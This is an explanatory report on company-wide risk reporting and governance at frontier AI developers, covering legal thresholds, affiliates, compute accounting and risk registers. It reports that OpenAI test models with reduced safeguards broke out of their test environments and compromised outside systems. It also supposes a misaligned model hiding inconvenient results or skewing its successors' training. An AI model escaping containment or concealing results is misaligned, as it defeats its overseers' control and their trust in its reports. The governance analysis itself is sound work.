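# Enterprise-wide risk reporting and governance in companies that develop frontier AI

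## How company-wide risk reporting differs from product safety review

Enterprise-wide risk reporting means recording the risks from all of a company's activities and reporting them to people who can act on them. At a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, those activities go well beyond the products on sale and include experimenting with models the public never sees, guarding research secrets, bringing in contractors, and serving on the committees that decide whether a model is safe enough to use. Product-level review is a narrower safety assessment of one model or product, which the developer usually does before release. Both are meant partly to catch catastrophic risks, meaning risks of mass casualties or very large damage.

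Outsiders mostly see the product safety reviews. A developer publishes a safety framework, which is its policy for assessing and limiting severe risks, and then issues a system card with each major model to report the model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. For example, in its *GPT-5.6 System Card*, dated 9 July 2026, OpenAI treated all three models in the family as "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and stated that its safeguards would "sufficiently minimize" those risks.

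That same month, during internal cybersecurity evaluations, OpenAI models compromised parts of the company's own research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026) and published a fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 26 August. According to that account, the main driver was a highly capable research model that the company used only internally, and the models involved were running with reduced safeguards.

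The release review may still have been right, because it dealt with the models that customers would get, with the launch safeguards in place. OpenAI claims in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) that the guardrails it uses in production would have detected the incident as unsafe. If that claim about its own product holds, the exposure lay in a research environment that a release review has little reason to examine. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were getting out of their test environments.

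### The two approaches compared

| | Product-level review | Enterprise-wide risk reporting |
|---|---|---|
| What it examines | One model or product, in the form due for release | All of the company's activities, including unreleased models, security, computing hardware, staff, contractors and decision-making bodies |
| What triggers it | A planned release or major update | The calendar, plus any incident or large change in what the company does |
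| When it happens | Usually before release | At regular intervals, whether or not a release is near |
| Who receives the result | The people deciding on the release, then the public through a system card | Senior management and the board, and in some cases a government office |

The most important difference is probably what triggers a review. A product review has to happen before a release date. Internal use, a developer's own use of a model, has no release date to force a review, and it includes unreleased models and versions with fewer safeguards than the public one. A developer that relies entirely on release reviews could use a powerful model for months before anyone has to assess it. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes a second OpenAI case from the same week in July, in which the company disclosed that it had withdrawn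 an unreleased model from internal use over safety concerns. The disclosure apparently came at least ten weeks after one of the incidents that led to the withdrawal.

Internal use of a model can cause harm without a break-in. Developers increasingly use their models to write the code for the next ones. Anthropic says its Claude models write over 80 per cent of its code, according to Transformer. A faulty model doing this work could skew experiments or hide inconvenient results, and the damage would already be done by the time its successors reached their own release reviews.

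Company-wide risk reporting also needs a different audience. People deciding on a launch can delay it or add safeguards, but they usually can't change the security budget, close a research programme or replace a department head. A risk that calls for one of those changes has to reach someone with the authority to make it.

### Origins in corporate and bank risk management

Accountants and bank supervisors developed most of the company-wide approach, for reasons unrelated to AI. The best-known corporate version is enterprise risk management. The Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), which is sponsored by five American accounting and auditing associations, issued a framework for it in 2004 and a revision in 2017. The revision, *Enterprise Risk Management*, describes it as the "culture, capabilities, and practices" that an organisation builds into setting and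 carrying out its strategy. Because a risk can start in one part of a company and cause damage in another, managers take a "portfolio view", adding up the risks the company has taken on, and report the result to the board. COSO also insists that an inventory of risks is not enough without practices for managing them.

The international counterpart is ISO 31000, from the International Organization for Standardization. ISO (2018) offers it as guidance for organisations of any size or sector, and companies cannot be certified as compliant with it. It is now due for revision.

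Both frameworks need some alteration to fit a frontier developer. ISO defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and COSO writes of creating and preserving value, so both start from what the organisation itself wants. But the worst outcomes of frontier AI would fall mostly on other people. A developer could apply either framework diligently and still treat a mass-casualty event as a very large legal liability. Avoiding harm to the public has to be one of the company's objectives before either framework will cover it, and both leave that choice to the company.

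Bank supervision is a closer parallel because it exists to protect people outside the firm. Since the Bank Holding Company Act of 1956, American law has provided for federal supervision of companies that control banks and of their subsidiaries. The Federal Reserve's *Consolidated Supervision of Bank Holding Companies and the Combined U.S. Operations* (2008) explains that financial trouble in one part of a group can spread quickly to the rest, and that large groups run their businesses across corporate boundaries. A supervisor who watches only one subsidiary therefore cannot properly monitor the risks that cross between subsidiaries.

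The financial crisis that began in 2007 exposed the same weakness in banks. The Basel Committee's *Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2013) records that many banks could not add up their exposures quickly and accurately across business lines and legal entities. The committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, responded with principles for group-wide reporting. For example, reports should warn of a breach of risk limits before it happens, and directors should know what the reports they receive leave out.

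Banks have found it hard to combine risk data from across the company. Nearly ten years after the principles appeared, the Basel Committee's *Progress in adopting the Principles for effective risk data aggregation* found that every bank it assessed still had work to do to meet them. Banks also have an advantage over AI developers because they can express most of their exposures in money. A developer has no common unit for comparing a badly guarded secret with a weakened committee.

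### Risks that are not properties of a model

The fullest argument for applying this way of thinking to AI is in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a proposal about legislation. Dean Ball has since become OpenAI's head of strategic futures. The paper contends that law should focus on the large companies at the frontier, which it could identify by a trait such as annual research spending, more than on particular models or their uses. Part of the argument is that a dangerous model is hard to define in law. The claim that bears on risk reporting is that rules about models, however well drafted, will miss some of the danger altogether.

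A reviewer could test every model a developer owns and find no sign of some failures elsewhere in the company. The developer might guard an important algorithmic secret poorly, allowing a foreign adversary to steal it and build powerful models of its own. It might fail to vet its staff, allowing an insider to sabotage the systems on which safety depends. Or it might quietly abolish an internal body whose job was to guard against such failures.

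In the next example, a developer has two models: a highly capable autonomous agent that lacks dangerous non-public knowledge about biological threats, and a much weaker model that has some of that knowledge. Each might pass its own review. The danger comes from the two working together, and its size depends on facts about the company, such as how it monitors internal deployments and who has access to what.

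Ball and Ramakrishnan support this by comparing banks with drug makers. Regulators approve drugs one at a time, which works because a medicine rarely becomes more dangerous through anything the manufacturer does after it ships. A failure in a bank's processes can make a safe financial product risky overnight. They liken frontier AI to banking because a widely used system needs continuous monitoring and a weakness in one of a developer's systems can spread to others. For example, a misaligned model might help to train its successors or monitor the company's security. The comparison seems right for models that a company runs on its own servers, but it is weaker for a model whose weights (the numerical values that make it up) the developer has published for anyone to download, because the developer can then do little to raise or lower the risk.

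Reviewing by release also requires deciding what counts as a new model, which is difficult in practice because developers constantly adjust and recombine the models they have. On 6 August, four weeks after the GPT-5.6 launch, OpenAI put updated versions of the models into ChatGPT while the July versions stayed in use in its coding tool, Codex, and in ChatGPT Work. OpenAI's system card for the update, *GPT-5.6* (2026), distinguishes the two sets by month. Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid the question by having a developer disclose at regular intervals any major new capability or dangerous tendency it has found in any model it is training, storing or deploying. Between those dates, the developer would also disclose any decision likely to bring a large gain in capability or a substantial added risk of severe harm, whatever it calls the change.

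Most of Ball and Ramakrishnan's cases are hypothetical. The cases show that a review confined to models would miss certain risks, but not that company-wide reporting would find them. Managers who quietly abolish a safety committee, for example, are unlikely to report it. Ball and Ramakrishnan say that it is not obvious how, or whether, to regulate such practices. They also take seriously the objection that dangerous capabilities may spread to firms well behind the frontier, in which case even excellent oversight of the leading companies would leave much of the danger unaddressed. They answer that the leading companies would still pose distinctive risks.

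### Abstraction errors

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes a related argument from the position of an outsider trying to judge a developer. It calls it an "abstraction error" to examine one part of an organisation and treat the result as a verdict on the whole, even when the examination is accurate. Ball and Ramakrishnan are both among the paper's many listed authors, so the two arguments are less independent than they look.

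The July incident is close to a textbook case of what the paper calls portfolio blindness. A developer keeps many models at once, including research models, previews for partners and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product, so a reviewer who examines only the flagship may miss something riskier elsewhere. Configuration drift happens when someone connects a new tool or relaxes a filter after a review. The model file stays the same, but the review's findings no longer describe the system in use.

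Parts that are safe separately can also be unsafe in combination, as in the example of the two models. Judging the parts separately can overstate the risk too, because strong controls around a model with worrying tendencies may keep the actual risk low. Finally, a company may protect its public service well but its model weights badly, and a thief who takes the weights can run the model without any of the public safeguards. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two frontier AI companies have already lost research-related intellectual property to theft, which makes Ball and Ramakrishnan's first example somewhat less hypothetical.

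To avoid such errors, the paper proposes looking at digital systems, computing hardware and governance practices together as sources of risk. Digital systems include the models and the filters and security software around them. Hardware is included because large training runs and internal deployments use a lot of it, even when they are unannounced, and a company that cannot account for its computing power may not fully understand its own activities. Governance covers who makes which decisions, how the company responds to incidents, and whether its culture tolerates cutting corners. Information about governance also helps readers judge the company's documents, since a risk assessment is less reliable if its writer had reason to please the people waiting to launch.

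No one has yet worked out how to combine the three into one judgement. Brundage and colleagues call for research into an organisation-level safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the company as a whole is acceptably safe. Until there is a method, a company-wide assessment will depend heavily on its author's judgement.

### What product review does well

Product review has much less of that problem because it gives people something definite to test. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three models, OpenAI checked whether it had reached "Critical", the cyber threshold above "High". OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that the model identified bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but did not produce a complete working attack on its own under the conditions tested. Other experts can dispute a result like that, and testers can repeat the test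 on the next model. It is hard to think of an equally clear test for whether a safety committee has lost its influence.

A product review also informs the decision to launch. If the results are bad, the company must delay the launch, restrict access, add safeguards or openly accept the risk. Brundage and colleagues, who want audits to go far beyond individual models, cite tests by two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, that found safety problems which developers fixed before release. A quarterly report to the board is not tied to a launch. Directors can read it and take no action, so a company has to decide in advance which findings will require someone to act.

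Product safety review and company-wide risk reporting each need information from the other. OpenAI concedes in its preview of Sol that benchmark thresholds cannot capture every way in which people may use a model or combine it with other tools. If a review finds that a model is good at discovering software flaws, the launch team should strengthen the public safeguards, and the rest of the company should ask who can run the model internally without those safeguards, on which machines, and who would notice if something went wrong. Reviewers, in turn, can only test the versions they know about, and they would learn of the others from a company-wide inventory.

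Bank supervisors already divide the work this way. The Federal Reserve relies as far as it can on other regulators' examinations of individual subsidiaries, and focuses on material risks that cut across the group or that no other regulator covers.

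## Which companies, affiliates and computing resources are counted

A company-wide report has to define what counts as part of the company. This is not obvious for AI developers, which belong to corporate groups, rent computers from other companies and give models to contractors. The laws that require reporting set a threshold for which companies must report, but they are less clear about which affiliates, models and computers the report must cover.

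### Three possible thresholds

The most common threshold is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training that adapts an existing model), reinforcement learning or other material modification. A developer can therefore pass the threshold well after the original run has finished.

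The threshold of 10^26 operations comes from an executive order that President Biden issued in October 2023. Bullock and colleagues (2024) write in *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* that a compute threshold is appealing because developers can estimate compute before training starts and others can check the number. The drawback is that compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that no finding in machine-learning research ties this particular threshold to catastrophic potential. Their example is o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics and almost certainly fell below the threshold.

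Very few models are publicly known to exceed the threshold of 10^26 operations. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a May 2026 count by the research group Epoch AI. The count lists three models above 10^26 operations (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. CSIS infers that SB 53's heavier duties would in practice apply only to xAI and OpenAI. That is probably too narrow, because the count is based on outside estimates and the law also covers training runs that have only just begun.

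California also sets a revenue threshold. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Every frontier developer must report serious incidents, but only large ones must publish a safety framework and send California summaries of the risks from internal use of their models, so the revenue test matters more than the compute test for company-wide reporting. A start-up that had raised billions from investors but sold nothing would escape these additional duties, however powerful its unreleased models were.

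Ball and Ramakrishnan's threshold would cover that start-up. Their sample text applies to any individual or entity that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration, and suggest that lawmakers could count spending on compute alone or combine spending with a compute test. They argue that the threshold would need less frequent updating, because the list of companies spending that much changes more slowly than the models do, and that legislators without technical training could understand it. Accountants would still have to decide which salaries and machines count as "research and development", which can be difficult in a company that also has other businesses, such as advertising or rockets.

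### Affiliates and owners

SB 53 defines an affiliate as "a person controlling, controlled by, or under common control with a specified person", whether directly or through intermediaries. "Person" includes companies, so parents, subsidiaries and sister companies all count towards the 500 million dollar threshold. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the State Senate's *S. 8828* rewrote, uses the same wording.

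Neither law's definitions explain what control is. A majority shareholder presumably has it, but it is unclear whether a cloud company does if it owns a large minority stake in a developer and supplies most of its computers.

California adds up the group's revenue to decide whether a developer is large, but places the duties on the developer alone. Even an affiliate that contributes most of the revenue doesn't have to publish a framework or report on its own activities. Bank supervision, by contrast, covers the whole group. A developer that wants its internal reports to cover its affiliates will have to decide for itself which ones to include.

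New York goes further by requiring large frontier developers to disclose their owners. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley, gives 1 January 2027 as the date from which these developers will need a current disclosure statement on file to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement must give all the developer's business names, its addresses and three contacts. If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, the statement must also list everyone who owns 5 per cent or more, or did so in the preceding five years. A publicly traded company must list only owners of 50 per cent or more.

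A listed company without a majority owner would therefore have no owner to name. Developers also don't have to list subsidiaries, sister companies or suppliers of computing power, although the state office that receives the statements can require more information. Developers must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes owner or the information materially changes. These renewals should at least reveal when one company in a group transfers a model to another.

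According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), New York's RAISE Act covers only models developed or operated at least partly in New York and exempts universities, while California's SB 53 has no such territorial limit.

### A worked example

Suppose one investor controls two companies, Larch and Rowan. Larch has annual revenue of $350 million and spends $600 million on AI research. Rowan has revenue of $200 million and spends $450 million. Together they produce a model that uses 8 × 10^25 operations for pretraining (the main training run on a broad data set) and another 3 × 10^25 for fine-tuning.

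| Threshold | Larch alone | Rowan alone | Together | Who is over the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue above $500 million | $350 million | $200 million | $550 million | Only the pair |
| AI research spending above $1 billion | $600 million | $450 million | $1.05 billion | Only the pair |
| More than 10^26 operations, if Larch does all the training | 1.1 × 10^26 | None | 1.1 × 10^26 | Larch by itself |
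| More than 10^26 operations, if Larch pretrains and Rowan fine-tunes | 8 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^26 | Only the pair |

If Larch does all the training, it is clearly a large frontier developer under California's law. It is a frontier developer because the law adds the computing used for fine-tuning to that used for pretraining; pretraining alone would have left it 20 per cent short of the threshold. It counts as large because the law adds the revenue of its affiliate, Rowan, to its own. Rowan has trained nothing and has no duties, even though Larch would not count as large without Rowan's revenue.

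The result is less certain under the spending threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample text refers to "an individual or entity" and does not mention affiliates, so read literally, it would cover neither company. Elsewhere they write about regulating related entities that act in concert, so they would presumably want the two budgets pooled. A legislature that adopted their wording would need to add a provision for pooling.

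Dividing the training between the companies exposes a gap in SB 53. The finished model took 1.1 × 10^26 operations, which is above the threshold. But the law defines a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" that much computing power, and neither company has. The provision on affiliates applies to revenue, not compute. California's lawyers could argue that Rowan also used Larch's compute by building on Larch's run, and they might win. New York's law handles this case better because its definition of a person includes joint ventures and any "group of persons acting in concert".

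The EU's AI Act would apply to both companies. It places its heaviest duties on models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a threshold Larch passes with pretraining alone. A company that modifies someone else's model can become a provider of the modified model. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* gives the European Commission's indicative test, which is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute that went into the original. Rowan used three-eighths, which is above that threshold.

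### Splitting a company to stay under the threshold

Larch and Rowan might have separated for ordinary business reasons, but Ball and Ramakrishnan consider a developer that deliberately sets up several companies and divides its research spending among them so that none reaches the threshold. They reply that American law already has ways to deal with this tactic. Bank regulators apply common-control tests to identify who has power over several companies. Under labour law's integrated-enterprise test, nominally separate firms count as one employer if they share such things as management, operations and ownership. In corporate law, a court can "pierce the veil", setting aside a company's separate legal identity to reach the people or companies behind it. Bankruptcy courts can pool the assets and debts of related companies.

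They expect these methods to work even better on AI developers, because so few companies can credibly claim to be at the frontier that it would be obvious if one split itself up in bad faith. This is persuasive for the largest developers, since a company known around the world for its models can't easily pass itself off as several small ones.

The reply is weaker for companies nearer the threshold, where fewer people are watching. Legislators can write common control into a statute in advance, as California has done for revenue. Veil-piercing depends on a court, usually after something has gone wrong, when the missing risk reports are already years late, and judges generally reserve it for abuse of the corporate form. These doctrines also do little about independent companies that divide the work under genuine contracts. If Larch and Rowan had different owners, each would keep its own revenue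 total, and California would have to rely on its argument about borrowed compute.

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes defining several legal entities in a formal partnership as a single developer, so that companies couldn't avoid a threshold by passing a half-finished model from one to the next. This seems better than waiting for a court to rule, though regulators would still have to find out that the partnership exists.

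### Dangerous developers that are too small to count

Any threshold based on size leaves out small companies, some of which may be dangerous. Governor Gavin Newsom gave this as a reason for vetoing SB 1047, California's earlier and stricter bill, in September 2024. In a passage quoted by CSIS, he warned that focusing on the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so.

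In SB 53's findings, the legislature acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may come to pose significant catastrophic risk and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". A draft of the bill would have required the attorney general to send the legislature a proposal if such developers became a danger, but the legislature dropped that requirement. The final law requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. That review won't extend the law to cover these developers, because the department's task is to keep the definitions aimed at well-resourced developers at the frontier.

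The EU's AI Office can designate a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk, which triggers the full set of duties. Michigan's House Bill 4668 would cover a model that cost more than $5 million in compute if its developer had spent over $100 million on developing models in the past year. CSIS thinks the drafters had in mind DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model that reportedly cost only about $6 million. The $100 million requirement would still exclude small companies.

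Lawmakers could instead regulate any developer whose model shows a dangerous capability, whatever the developer's size. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this would encourage developers to avoid regulation by not looking for dangerous capabilities. They say they have no very good answer for risky developers behind the frontier. If there were only a few, a separate set of company rules might work. If there were many, governments might have to restrict the possession of powerful models, which would somewhat reduce personal liberty, and spend heavily on making infrastructure harder to attack.

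The case for requiring reports from large developers remains just as strong, because they have more models, more staff and more places for a risk to go unnoticed.

SB 53's duties to assess and report catastrophic risk apply to frontier models, those trained with more than 10^26 operations, so they can miss smaller models inside large companies. In Ball and Ramakrishnan's example of two models that are dangerous only together, the weaker one could easily fall below that threshold. The company would then be covered by the law but would not have to assess the weaker model.

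### What counts as training compute

The compute total in the Larch example was only 10 per cent above the threshold. In its guidelines on general-purpose AI models, the European Commission (2025) accepts compute estimates with an error margin of 30 per cent. With that margin, a developer that reported 1.1 × 10^26 operations might have used anything between about 0.8 and 1.4 × 10^26, so its true total could be below the threshold.

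Developers also have to decide which compute to count. The Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. For example, a developer that generates 100 pieces of synthetic training data (data produced by a model) and keeps the best ten must count the compute for all 100, unless the data are publicly accessible. Developers may leave out compute used for evaluations, for failed data-generation experiments whose results they discard, and for training a "parent" or "teacher" model whose outputs they use to train another model (distillation).

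Casper and colleagues would allow fewer exclusions. They want developers to count abandoned branches of a project, teacher models and services bought from others, because a developer could otherwise shift much of its work into whatever category is exempt. They cite DeepSeek-V3, for which the company reported direct development costs of less than $6 million, leaving out the cost of the more powerful model V3 had learned from. They criticize guidelines from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, for the same reason, since these recommend counting only the end-to-end training run and leaving out discarded branches.

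| Type of work | SB 53 | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counted | Counted | Counted |
| Synthetic data that the developer discards | Not addressed | Counted, unless publicly accessible | Counted |
| Abandoned experiments | Not addressed | Left out if they only taught the staff something | Counted |
| Teacher models used for distillation | Not addressed | Left out | Counted, unless freely available from others |
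| Fine-tuning done only to make a model safer | Counted | Counted | Left out |

Casper and colleagues would exempt work done purely for safety so that developers have no reason to skimp on it. Developers could label ordinary product work as safety work, so each exemption would need a written justification that an auditor could check. Casper and colleagues would also have developers file an itemised report, much like a financial account, and would set separate thresholds for compute and cost, covering any model that passes either one. SB 1047 required a model to pass both, so it would not have covered a model that became cheap to train.

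SB 53 doesn't settle whether computing used to generate discarded synthetic data counts, and this can determine whether a company crosses California's threshold. Suppose that Larch, in the earlier example, does all the training but spends only 1.5 × 10^25 operations on fine-tuning, for a total of 9.5 × 10^25. It also spends 1 × 10^25 on generating private synthetic data and keeps a tenth of the results. The Commission's method counts all of that generation, which brings the total to 1.05 × 10^26 and puts Larch over the threshold. If Larch counts only the data it kept, the total is 9.6 × 10^25, and it stays under.

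Compute thresholds will get harder to apply. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask what should happen when a model keeps learning after release, since every operation it performs might then count as training. They also ask about a developer that uses a covered model to discover a more efficient design, then trains a powerful successor with less compute than the threshold. The second case is plausible because models already write much of developers' own code.

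For now, a developer in California calculates its own compute total, and SB 53 does not require it to publish or file the figure. When the Department of Technology reviews the law's definitions, it must consider whether outsiders could verify who is covered, so the legislature was evidently aware that verification is difficult.

### Rented clouds, partners' clusters and contractors' machines

Under SB 53, the duty to report falls on the developer, not the data centre's owner, when a developer trains a model in a rented data centre. The law's definition of catastrophic risk covers the development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model, regardless of who owns the hardware.

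SB 1047 would have placed duties on the operators of computing clusters, including "know-your-customer" checks like those banks make on people who open accounts. According to CSIS, both SB 53 and the final version of New York's act put obligations only on model developers, and the EU never seriously considered extending its duties to compute providers. Limiting duties to developers spares cloud companies a good deal of paperwork, but it also means that nobody except the developer is obliged to tell the state about an unusually large training run.

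A cloud operator may hold evidence that the developer needs. It can usually see which machines a customer is using, how much power they draw and how much data enters and leaves, while the customer's own logs record what the model was doing. Investigators of a serious incident would want both sets of records. SB 53 doesn't require the operator to keep its logs or hand them over, so the developer has to secure both in the contract. Routine compute accounting can also depend on a supplier's records. Casper and colleagues note that a developer querying another company's closed model often can't know how much compute the queries used, although the bill will show what they cost.

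How a partner's cluster is treated depends on what the partner does. A partner that only supplies the machines is in the same position as a cloud company. One that helps train the model may be part of a single developer under New York's definition of a person, but possibly not under California's. A partner that receives the model for its own use is a customer under either state's law. Giving it the model is then a deployment, so the developer must publish a report about the model, but the developer's reports on internal use do not cover the partner's activities.

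In both California and New York, giving a model to an outside party such as a contractor mainly for development or evaluation is not a deployment, so it triggers no public report. The developer must still report a critical safety incident involving its model, regardless of whose machines it happens on. In California, the deadline runs from the day the developer discovers the incident. In New York, it runs from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or has good reason to believe one has. If the contractor holds the only logs, the start of the deadline depends on how soon the contractor checks them and notifies the developer. A developer that wants to know earlier needs a contract that sets a time limit for notification and gives it direct access to the logs.

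SB 53 may only partly cover government work. It does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government.

### Anthropic, SpaceX and xAI

Two data centres illustrate most of these boundary problems. The rocket company SpaceX owns COLOSSUS and COLOSSUS II, in Memphis and Mississippi, through its purchase of Elon Musk's AI company xAI. In a passage of its May 2026 share prospectus reproduced by Willison (2026), SpaceX stated that it was training its Grok 5 model at COLOSSUS II. It also disclosed that Anthropic had agreed to pay 1.25 billion dollars a month until May 2029 for computing capacity across the two sites, with a reduced fee in May and June 2026 while the capacity grew. Engadget's *The SpaceX IPO plans are now public* reported the same terms.

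Grok's developer and the owner of its machines belong to the same group. xAI bought the parent company of the social network X in March 2025, and SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 (Manuel, 2026, *SpaceX Files Its S-1*). The AI segment, which includes X's advertising, accounted for 3.2 billion dollars of the group's 18.7 billion in revenue for 2025, according to a summary of the filing by the investor Tunguz. Both figures are far above 500 million, so the developer counts as large with or without California's pooling rule. The merger matters more for the scope of a company-wide report, because the people who run the data centres, the social network and the rockets now answer to the same parent. SB 53 lets the company decide how much of the group to include.

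It is harder to tell which companies outside SpaceX's own subsidiaries belong to the group. In its *S-1/A*, an amended prospectus, SpaceX expected to be a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules once its shares were listed, which means that one holder or group has more than half of the voting power. Any other company under the same control would be an affiliate. Tesla, which Manuel names with Intel as a partner in SpaceX's chip-making venture, is a difficult case because Musk runs both companies, but California didn't define "control", so it is unclear whether that amounts to common control. Listing would also reduce what the group must tell New York about its owners, because it would have to name only those with at least half of the company, while a private company must name everyone with at least 5 per cent.

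Anthropic rents computing capacity from SpaceX, a competitor. Buying capacity doesn't normally make a customer an affiliate of its supplier, so Anthropic alone has to report on the models it runs there. SpaceX has duties over Grok but not Claude, even if both are running in the same building. Anthropic's safety framework must describe how it protects unreleased model weights from both insiders and outsiders, and on the rented hardware the outsiders include SpaceX's staff. Either company can end the agreements on 90 days' notice, so Anthropic might have to move that work to different machines, with different staff and logs, in roughly the time between two quarterly risk reports.

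## How risks are identified and recorded across a company

Once a company has decided which affiliates, machines and partners its reports will cover, it has to find and record the risks within that scope. Companies usually use a risk register, a maintained list that gives each risk an owner, controls, warning indicators and a review date. SB 53 doesn't require developers to keep one. The most detailed official guidance on finding and recording risks is in the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which independent experts wrote to help developers comply with the EU's AI Act.

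Signing the Code is voluntary. The Georgetown University research centre CSET (2025) explains that regulators will presume that companies following the Code comply with the Act. This gives companies a strong reason to sign, although Meta said it would not. The Code deals with risks one model at a time, so a company that wants a company-wide record has to extend it.

### Listing models, activities and outside parties

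Identifying risks starts with an inventory of models. The Code's glossary generally defines a "model" as all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced versions and the same versions with few or no safeguards. The inventory should therefore include research checkpoints (copies saved partway through training) and "helpful-only" versions that do not refuse dangerous requests, even if no customer will ever use them. The Code's security measures also call for a secure internal registry of every device and location where the company stores an unreleased model's weights.

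A useful inventory would have a line for each model version that records its safeguards, where its weights are, who can run it and what tools it can use. A list of released products would have left out the internal research model that OpenAI described as the main driver of its July incident.

The Code's rules on identifying and recording risks are in its safety and security chapter, which covers only models that pose "systemic risk" under the AI Act. The chapter's security measures also don't apply to a model less capable than one that anyone can download. Either limit could exclude the weaker model in Ball and Ramakrishnan's pair, as SB 53's compute threshold could. A company-wide inventory should also include small models that have unusual knowledge or permissions.

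The next list covers what the company does with its models and who else takes part. Signatories to the Code already have to tell the EU's AI Office how they use a model, including any use in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models. For contractors and cloud companies, the list should also record whose machines they use and who holds the logs. Computing bills and purchase orders are a good check on both lists because they usually show experiments that teams forgot to register.

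### Turning the lists into risk scenarios

Under the European Commission's Code, companies start with five broad types of risk: to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. They list possible risks of each type, drawing on past incidents, near misses and what they know about similar models. They then consider, for example, how fast the harm could spread and whether it could be reversed. The final list must always include four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour.

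For each risk, the company then writes scenarios, each describing a specific chain of events. A scenario for "cyberattacks", for example, specifies the model version, the person or fault that starts the chain, the safeguard that fails and the people harmed. Each step is a point where the company could intervene, whereas an entry with only "cyber risk: high" doesn't show the risk's owner what to do.

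This process works best for risks that someone has already thought of. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published frameworks of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median company scored 18 per cent overall, and most scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. The scores reflect only what companies promise in public, so some companies may do more in private. The Code requires some open-ended testing, in which testers look for unexpected behaviour without a fixed list of tasks.

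### Owners, controls, indicators and review dates

Each risk needs a named owner. Under the Code's preferred arrangement, the executives who run the activities that create a risk, such as the head of research, own that risk and delegate parts of it to the managers below them. These people can stop an experiment, which a compliance officer often can't. But they also have a reason to rate their own projects as safe, so risk officers and auditors have to challenge the entries.

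Controls are measures that make a scenario less likely or less harmful. Stelling and colleagues recommend pairs of indicators to show whether controls are sufficient as risk grows. A key risk indicator is a measurable sign of how large the risk is, and a key control indicator is a measurable sign of how well the controls work. If the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must also reach its own, or the company pauses.

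METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a research organisation that evaluates AI models, includes a possible risk threshold for cyberattacks. A model reaches the threshold if it can solve hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours, and does so half of the time. A company might then require its monitoring to catch, for example, 99 per cent of simulated attacks before the work continues. Whether 99 per cent is enough depends on how much risk the company is willing to accept. In the SaferAI scoring by Stelling and colleagues, all twelve companies scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they are willing to accept.

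Under the Code, companies update their reports on their most capable marketed models at least every six months, with some exceptions, and sooner after a serious incident, a near miss or a material change. Six months is a long time between updates for an unreleased model, which may change every week. METR's template has lighter checks at earlier points, such as before a new team gets access to a model, before the model gets new tools, and before the company uses it to run significant internal operations. A company can use the same events to bring forward review dates in its risk register.

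### A complete register entry

Suppose Larch, the fictional developer from the compute example, hires a fictional contractor called Quill Testing to test the hacking abilities of its unreleased model Alder. Larch's entry might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number and date | 41, opened 1 March 2027 |
| Model and version | Alder, research checkpoint of 20 February. Unreleased, with refusals removed |
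| Activity | Six weeks of cybersecurity tests, 8 March to 16 April |
| Outside party | Quill Testing. Eight named testers work remotely; the weights stay on Larch's servers |
| Scenario | An intruder steals a tester's login and uses Alder to attack a hospital network. Larch finds out days later because nobody was watching the session logs |
| Rating | Severity critical; likelihood "unlikely". Low confidence, because there are no comparable cases to count |
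| Owner | Dana Whitlock, head of cyber research, who can end the tests |
| Controls | Two-step login; an hourly limit on output; live copies of Quill's session logs; a contract that gives Quill 12 hours to report a suspected breach |
| Shared dependencies | The login check and the log alerts both run on Larch's identity service |
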